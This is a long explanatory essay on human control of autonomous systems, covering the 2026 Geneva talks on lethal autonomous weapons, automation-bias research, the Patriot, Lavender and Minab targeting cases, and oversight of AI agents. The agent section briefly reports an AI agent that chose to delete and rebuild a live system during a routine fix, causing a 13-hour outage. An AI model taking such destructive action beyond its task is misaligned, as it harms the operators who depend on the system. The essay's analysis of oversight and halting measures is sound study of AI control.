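The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026 an expert group, the GGE on LAWS, drafted "elements" that a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of such weapons lawful. It listed these measures, among others:

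- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

A separate provision prohibited any use of these weapons if people couldn't anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require.

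The United States had opposed the central phrase for some time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued that the term was new and not part of existing law, that states understood it differently, and that joining judgment and control "in a single package" would only leave more room for interpretation. American diplomats wanted the group to spell out existing law and the measures that help armies follow it.

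In the final week the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, offered a compromise that changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". A further sentence explained that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of an attack that it will be lawful. The word "meaningful" had been removed from the main phrase long before. A side event at the talks on 1 September had the words *the Retreat from "Meaningful"* in its title (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2026).

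The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, although the meeting ran past midnight; the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and described it as requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

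The safeguards around the phrase weakened. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to design and development, to ethics, and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with a June draft and finds that the final report also dropped the limit on the number of engagements and the prohibition on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit.

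Hankyoreh 21 also reports that the rule against a weapon changing its own mission was cut. This is less certain, because the United Nations transcript shows Türkiye still explaining its reading of a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption. Either the rule was cut very late or some weaker version survived.

The drafting was difficult, and the chair dropped one paragraph because of a dispute over a single word. The paragraph told states not to make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, but the chair thought "should" would weaken duties that already exist, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of 3 September.

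The report's description of an autonomous weapon determines which systems need this control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, it covers a ship's defence system that could also select and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself, even if the navy uses the system only against missiles. The chair also distinguished a weapon that selects its own target within a class, as the drone does with trucks, from one sent against a particular formation that personnel have chosen.

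### Why some states feared constant control and others feared dilution

Israel welcomed the change of order. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests ongoing human control while the weapon operates. People can also exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Israel denied that the laws of war require a human determination for each use.

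The United Kingdom had a different reason. It agreed that humans must make the legal judgments, but argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an armed force within the law. The others include rules, procedures and technical limits that apply over the whole life of a weapon system, and a text that concentrated on one person at one moment could miss them.

Ireland's counter-proposal would require people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

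On the other side, Panama rejected the complaint that human control is a vague idea, since states had been discussing it for more than ten years. It argued that control is also needed to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon carries out what would be a war crime. Bangladesh feared that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". It also objected to the draft introducing its measures with expressions such as "include inter alia", which it said "risk turning essential safeguards into options".

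Israel wanted the items on the list to be optional. It proposed that measures of control "can include, where appropriate" those items, and Canada likewise said the measures were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC answered that the list was already a minimum and set no thresholds, so making it optional would leave it meaningless.

Pakistan worried that if a text said "human judgment" but only "control", someone could read it as allowing a machine to control itself. Like Pakistan, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked that "human" apply to both words. Earlier that year, its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had said that the term mattered less than what it described, and had asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

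Human Rights Watch (2025) was more worried about timing. It argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on a situation that changes quickly. It added that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. This worry has a basis in the record, since all the means Israel listed come before the weapon starts operating.

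### Which disagreements are about words?

Several of these disputes are mostly about wording. The order of "judgment" and "control" changes little if the next sentence makes clear that human beings exercise the control, and Greece, Finland and Denmark were willing to accept the new order. The choice of law also matters less than it first appears. Human Rights Watch complains that the report now covers only international humanitarian law, the laws of war. But the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is wider, and Norway understood similar wording to include human rights law wherever that applies in war.

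The argument over constant control is also partly a misunderstanding. Norway, Pakistan and China all wanted to keep the phrase "human judgment and control", but they accepted text saying that the phrase doesn't mean constant control. Norway told Singapore that it read the Irish proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgment at some point, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Singapore's air defence could meet this standard without a human veto over each interception, because an officer judges that it is lawful to switch the system on and can pause it if an airliner strays into range.

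Disagreement remains about what happens when circumstances change after launch. The chair's compromise made human control conditional on a determination that the attack would be lawful. Norway said that a determination before activation is sometimes enough but not always, and cited Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

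This rule has a gap when weapons are autonomous. If the drone has no link to anyone, nothing becomes apparent to a person after launch, so its officer might never have a duty to call off the attack. Norway's wording would close the gap by requiring that people remain able to act on a new judgment whenever the law calls for one. Several states, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, haven't joined the protocol, although many lawyers think that much of Article 57 binds them as customary law.

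Pakistan described the same disagreement as one between care and capacity. An officer who studies the town carefully, launches the drone and then can't reach it has shown care but lacks the capacity to stop it. Pakistan suspected that the American idea of "giving effect" to a judgment might require only care.

Finland raised the best objection to the Irish wording: every weapon has a point of no return. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so a rule that humans must be able to intervene at any moment would forbid ordinary artillery. Finland added that an autonomous weapon might abort an attack by itself after a human no longer could. This is an advantage if, for instance, a drone recognizes a red cross on a truck's roof. But the drone can abort only for reasons its designers anticipated, and people are needed most to recognize the reasons the designers missed.

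Finland's point suggests a better test than whether control is constant. A designer can measure the time between the last moment anyone could stop the weapon and the moment it strikes, and consider what could change in between. The interval is perhaps a minute for a shell. It can be six hours for the drone without a link, and may be a few seconds with a working link. Israel's proposed wording could permit the drone without a link if its use would comply with the laws of war. Norway's would permit it only if the flight was so short, or the place so empty, that no new judgment could be needed.

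Norway has the better case where civilians are present, because a legal judgment with a one-in-four chance of being out of date is a weak basis for killing someone. But an enemy who can jam the link could then prevent some lawful attacks. An army would have to have its drones fly home when they lose contact, or send them only where few civilians could appear. This would be a serious disadvantage for a country defending itself against an invader that jams everything, and it explains some of the resistance better than confusion about words does.

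The lost safeguards matter for the same reason. States that want to rely on decisions made before launch should care most about predictability, because nobody can set sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. Yet Israel wanted the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects removed from the prohibition. Israel argued, according to Hankyoreh 21, that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, and that surprises are common in battle. The United States called the prohibition redundant, since another paragraph already required lawful use.

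Türkiye said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Both are right, so a future text could require adequate predictability in the intended conditions. Without some such requirement, there is little basis for treating decisions made before launch as control.

The limit on engagements is an intermediate case. Norway conceded that the draft's broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the limit but wanted to keep it explicit, because stopping for new authorization is a practical way to keep a weapon's conduct in line with the commander's intent. Leaving the limit implicit makes no difference for states that accept the idea, but states that don't now have one less sentence to explain away.

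### The November conference

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two plans proposed beforehand. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the conference's work on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

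Support for a treaty was broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's voting members, a majority. By the middle of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST, a legal news service. JURIST names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the effort. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

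A majority isn't enough under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons. It had said in September that human control is important but that each state should choose what form it takes. Türkiye had put on record that the expert group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The states instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting ends whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", while the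 ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" affects what diplomats will agree to write. A government that thinks a text may become binding has reason to oppose every "must", as several did in September, while one that expects a voluntary framework can accept stronger language and later ignore it. For the next two years, how each government reads existing law will determine whether anyone must be able to call back a drone over a town.

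## Giving the person time, information, skill and authority

Anyone who supervises an autonomous system needs time, information, skill and authority. For example, a radio link to the drone over the town is useful only if the officer notices that families have come home, understands that some of the trucks now belong to those families, and feels free to cancel the attack. Automation tends to make all four needs harder to meet.

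### Why good operators become poor supervisors

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. The operator therefore takes over when something has already gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

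Bainbridge argues that operators can lose their skill at controlling a plant if they only monitor it. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An operator who has only watched screens for years may make the same mistake, and then can't tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings.

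Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

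Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because no alarm went off, or to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute both errors mainly to attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to a machine that is usually right. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so the habit grows stronger. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the machine without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

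The habit of skipping checks is partly reasonable. If a machine is wrong once in a hundred cases, 99 of every hundred checks find nothing, and a busy person has other uses for that time. Telling people to stay vigilant contradicts their daily experience, so designers should expect it to have little effect.

A little knowledge of AI may increase automation bias, while more knowledge may reduce it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate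 background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

Their curve, however, measures how willing participants were to change an answer, and some of those changes were improvements. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so for many of them following advice was no worse than relying on what they saw.

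A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), is more informative about soldiers. It gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

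Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped. But the surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their education. The cadets also worked on one task for about twelve minutes, without the months of uneventful duty and competing work in which attention drifts. The experiment gives some hope that training improves people's judgment of a single piece of advice, but it doesn't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about long shifts.

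### Time

Suppose a reviewer has 400 benefit cases to check in an eight-hour day. That allows 72 seconds for each, without a break. Some cases take much longer, and if 20 of them need 15 minutes each, only 28 seconds remain for each of the other 380. The reviewer also has to spot the 20 difficult ones in a quick first look.

To give reviewers more time for each case, a designer can hire more of them, send them only the risky cases or slow the system down. The designer must also decide what happens when time runs out. For example, if a system recommends stopping someone's benefits, a rushed reviewer can put the case aside as long as the benefits continue until someone has looked at it. If the benefits stop automatically, the recommendation takes effect without review. A manager can often see from the records that time is too short, because reviewers take about as long over hard cases as over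 easy ones, or speed up when the queue grows.

In a car, the time available may be a few seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little, so the designer has to plan for the slower ones.

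People also need time to regain steady control after they take over. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. A plant operator may need longer. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable.

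### Information

Automation can hide the information a supervisor needs most. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little more each hour. The display shows a normal level until the valve is fully open, and then the level falls fast. Bainbridge recommends that the system report unusual corrections as well as unusual results, and that it fail obviously. In this case, the display should show how far open the valve is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

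An AI system can also explain its output, but an explanation can raise people's trust without improving their judgment. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians still didn't discount the advice.

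Explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. An explanation that let people check the answer quickly made them less likely to accept a wrong one in hard mazes, but made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without it.

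This suggests that an explanation should give the reviewer something to check against a source other than the machine, in less time than it would take to redo the work. A reviewer can check "No payslip for March" by looking in the file, but "High risk, mainly because of income history" only describes the machine's reasoning. A designer can also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation. That takes time, so it suits a few serious cases better than 400 a day. Reviewers whose written reasons mostly repeat the machine's wording probably aren't using any information of their own.

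### Skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from a 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, bowel examinations in which they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Sánchez points out that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of such a loss.

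A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Once it was removed, their rate, adjusted for the patients they saw, was no different from before they used it, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the improvement.

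The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one look less likely, at least after short use of AI. But the experienced doctors averaged only about 180 examinations each with AI, and AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trials also used different measures. Researchers don't yet know whether several years of routine use would weaken doctors' skills.

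Skills that people never acquire may be a bigger problem. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who worked with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those who worked without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which a supervisor of AI-written code has to do.

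Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is unsafe or too expensive, they need a simulator, which must be very realistic if they have to learn fast reactions. Operators can't rehearse faults that no one has anticipated, so training should also teach general ways of working out what is wrong. The more reliable the system is, the less its operators learn from ordinary work and the more the company has to spend on training them. If operators avoid manual control, or nobody on a shift has ever handled a real failure, that is a sign that the company hasn't spent enough.

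### Authority

A reviewer may have the time to find an error and the skill to recognize it but no practical freedom to correct it. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news site STAT on case managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. An algorithm predicted how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The company said that the prediction was only a guide and didn't decide coverage. But the case managers' superiors told them to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and those who didn't risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so they had no room to allow for a patient who healed slowly.

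Penalties for overruling a system can be subtler than dismissal. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a supervisor's signature, busy reviewers will agree. A radiologist who overrules an AI may also face a greater risk in court. An organization can reduce the pressure to agree by asking reviewers to explain a sample of their agreements as well as their disagreements. It can also promise not to punish anyone who stops the system in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary.

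Such a promise will lead some people to stop the system too often. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. The operators either didn't trust the machine or disliked just watching it, and punishing them would have hidden the reason. The better response to frequent stops is to find out whether the operators have seen a problem, need better information or want some work to do.

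### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. The crews lacked sufficient time, information, skill and authority. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

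The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the missile crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. After the aircraft was shot down, commanders told their units to keep the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired.

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how that safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the officer had unknowingly given an order to fire, and the first launcher to become ready did so. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F-18.

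| Need | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Time | About a minute for the Tornado, and often less for a ballistic missile |
| Information | The system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, and batteries had weak links to other radars and even to their own headquarters |
| Skill | After the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut crews' training and experience, and it taught operators to trust the software |
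| Authority | Crews could stop a launch, but automatic mode gave them few points at which to influence it, and their commanders expected them to trust it |

The findings about information and trust come from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. It also noted that the automatic settings were unsuitable for this war. Crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of the thirteen apparent missiles on the crews' screens would have been friendly aircraft. Training crews to trust the screen makes sense against a massed missile attack, but not when that many apparent missiles could be friendly aircraft. The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since crews engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage. It recommended more operator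 control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) instead blames the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Ding argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The argument is plausible for the false missile tracks but less convincing for the F-18, because an officer who knew which mode the batteries were in would have left the launchers on standby.

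After the loss of the F-18, while the war was still going on, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but crews would often have had too little time to get permission to fire at another ballistic missile. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley, who had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In Hawley's experience, commanders claim to have "positive human control" when they have little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

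Distrusting automated systems more doesn't always prevent accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is another accident that Ding traces to choices in software development. On either account, the crew needed a display they could understand within minutes, and they needed practice using it under pressure.

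### Gaza and Minab

Accounts of AI-assisted targeting raise the same questions but rest on much less evidence. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. According to the investigation, the main check was that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

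The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, also think the claim that each target was reviewed in seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much uncertainty commanders chose to accept.

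These accounts would call for different remedies. If Abraham's sources are right, more time alone would have achieved little, because checking only whether a target is male can't identify a male civilian, however long the check takes. The reviewers needed other information and the authority to reject a target. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may have applied the rules properly, and the rules were at fault. Records of how long reviewers took, how many targets they refused and what thresholds commanders set could resolve much of this disagreement, but the army hasn't published them.

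The second case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system supplied by Palantir, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent on the school. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller team has fewer people who might notice an outdated database entry.

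Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

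Officials' explanations may all be true, but each points to a different need. A careful reviewer with an hour to spare would still approve a strike if every source on the screen was years old. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, the person who gave it lacked authority. To show that staff relied too much on AI, investigators would have to establish what the software recommended and which checks people skipped because of it. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public didn't know who approved the target, what they saw or how long they had.

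### AI agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent can carry out several commands while its user is still reading the first. It can be made to ask permission before each action, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions were no doubt harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But approving nearly every request creates the conditions for automation bias.

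Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Signals in the Noise*, they conclude from a literature review and 14 expert interviews that as agents prove useful, people review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

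Both could be happening. More interruptions show that experienced users are still paying some attention, but not whether they interrupt at the right moments. An agent that works unattended for 40 minutes may do damage while its user is reading something else.

Approving a plan is a better use of the user's time than approving every step. A user who spends ten minutes on a one-page plan can think more carefully than one who spends a second or two on each of 300 commands. However, a plan may leave out the dangerous detail. For example, a plan to "tidy up the old files" lets the agent decide which files are old. The plan should list what the agent will delete, send or pay for, and the agent should have to ask for approval again if that list changes. Baum and colleagues also suggest trying out instructions in simulated runs, which can expose a misunderstanding before it affects anyone.

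Permissions enforce the limits that a plan only describes. Bollinger and colleagues recount how an agent at Amazon's cloud business was fixing a routine bug in December 2025 when it decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. Whichever was at fault, an agent without permission to delete the live system couldn't have caused the outage, even if it reasoned badly and no one was watching.

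Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a service receiving a structured command from an agent can check who is asking, for what purpose and with what values, but that such checks are much harder when the agent moves a mouse around a screen. Narrow permissions are therefore easier to set for structured commands. Zhu and Cai also want users to verify the actual result instead of asking the agent whether it succeeded. For a payment, that means checking the bank's record. It is sensible to let the agent do freely whatever its user can easily undo, and to require human approval for the rest.

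Some harm will still get past these limits, so people also need the power to halt an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a model's output in one of the company's own jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts twice a second could take 70 more actions in that time, and a thousand such agents could take 70,000. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so if a person takes ten minutes to notice the problem and decide, a faster switch would make little difference. Harm that happens within seconds has to be limited automatically, such as by a cap on spending or on the number of deletions.

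Stopping an autonomous system can itself cause damage. Bainbridge distinguished a plant that can shut down with little loss, and should do so automatically, from an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records is more like the aircraft, because a sudden halt could leave some records in neither the old system nor the new one. The designer can avoid this by having the agent regularly save a complete copy that the hospital can restore. Otherwise, the person authorized to stop the agent will have good reason to hesitate.

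## Testing whether the control works

A hospital can give someone the time, information, skill and authority to stop an AI agent and still not know whether this person would stop it when necessary. Finding out requires a test with criteria. Researchers have proposed several sets, which largely overlap on what a person in control must have. None includes minimum levels, so whoever runs the test has to set them, preferably before seeing the results.

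### Four sets of criteria

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties of a system:

- It has a stated "moral operational design domain" and stays inside it. Carmakers already state the roads and weather in which their software can work. The moral version adds where and how people ought to use it. A hammer can injure someone, but that is outside its proper use.
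- The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver believes that the car is steering when the software has left the steering to the driver.
- Responsibility matches ability and authority. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone making a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they answer for it, and an investigator should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

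Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply these four properties to an employer whose software scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. A manager who merely signs the resulting list has the authority to hire but not the ability to judge the scores. The employer, the applicants and the developers would also have to agree on what "teamwork" means in this job. On this account, meaningful human control requires at least some degree of all four properties, but having them may not be enough.

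Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person. They think someone's oversight is effective if and only if that person has:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button doesn't provide;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognize a risk and choose an action that reduces it;
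- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which hours of dull watching can take away;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

Meeting the first three conditions makes someone morally responsible for the result, but not necessarily an effective overseer. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour may meet all three.

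For *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and arrived at nine principles. Besides tracking and tracing, these are to distinguish people close to the system's operation from distant ones such as regulators, consider the whole system, use the concept for both design and evaluation, keep updating the system and its users, involve everyone with a stake, settle how person and machine share control, and provide a backup. The principle about updating matters most for testing, because test results go out of date as drivers gain experience and software changes with each version.

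The newest set came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three layers: people who watch individual outputs, people who look for patterns and repair the system, and people who enforce the rules. In each layer, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and people notice and correctly interpret it. Intervening requires a person able to act and a feasible action. These conditions help to diagnose failures. If a radiologist misses a brain bleed, the display may have hidden it, she may have overlooked it, or she may have seen and dismissed it, and each problem needs a different repair.

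Gaube and colleagues also wrote a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. Completing a template can expose such flaws, but it can't show that the overseers catch errors. The seminar left some questions open, including how to evaluate overseers' effectiveness.

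| What control requires | Who requires it | Evidence | How well can anyone measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated limits on use | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Written limits, and records showing that the system stayed within them | Well for roads or weather, poorly for moral limits |
| Power to change the outcome | All four | A rehearsed stop, and overrides that took effect | Well |
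| Enough knowledge to recognize an error | All four | Catch rate and false override rate | Well, if someone knows the right answers |
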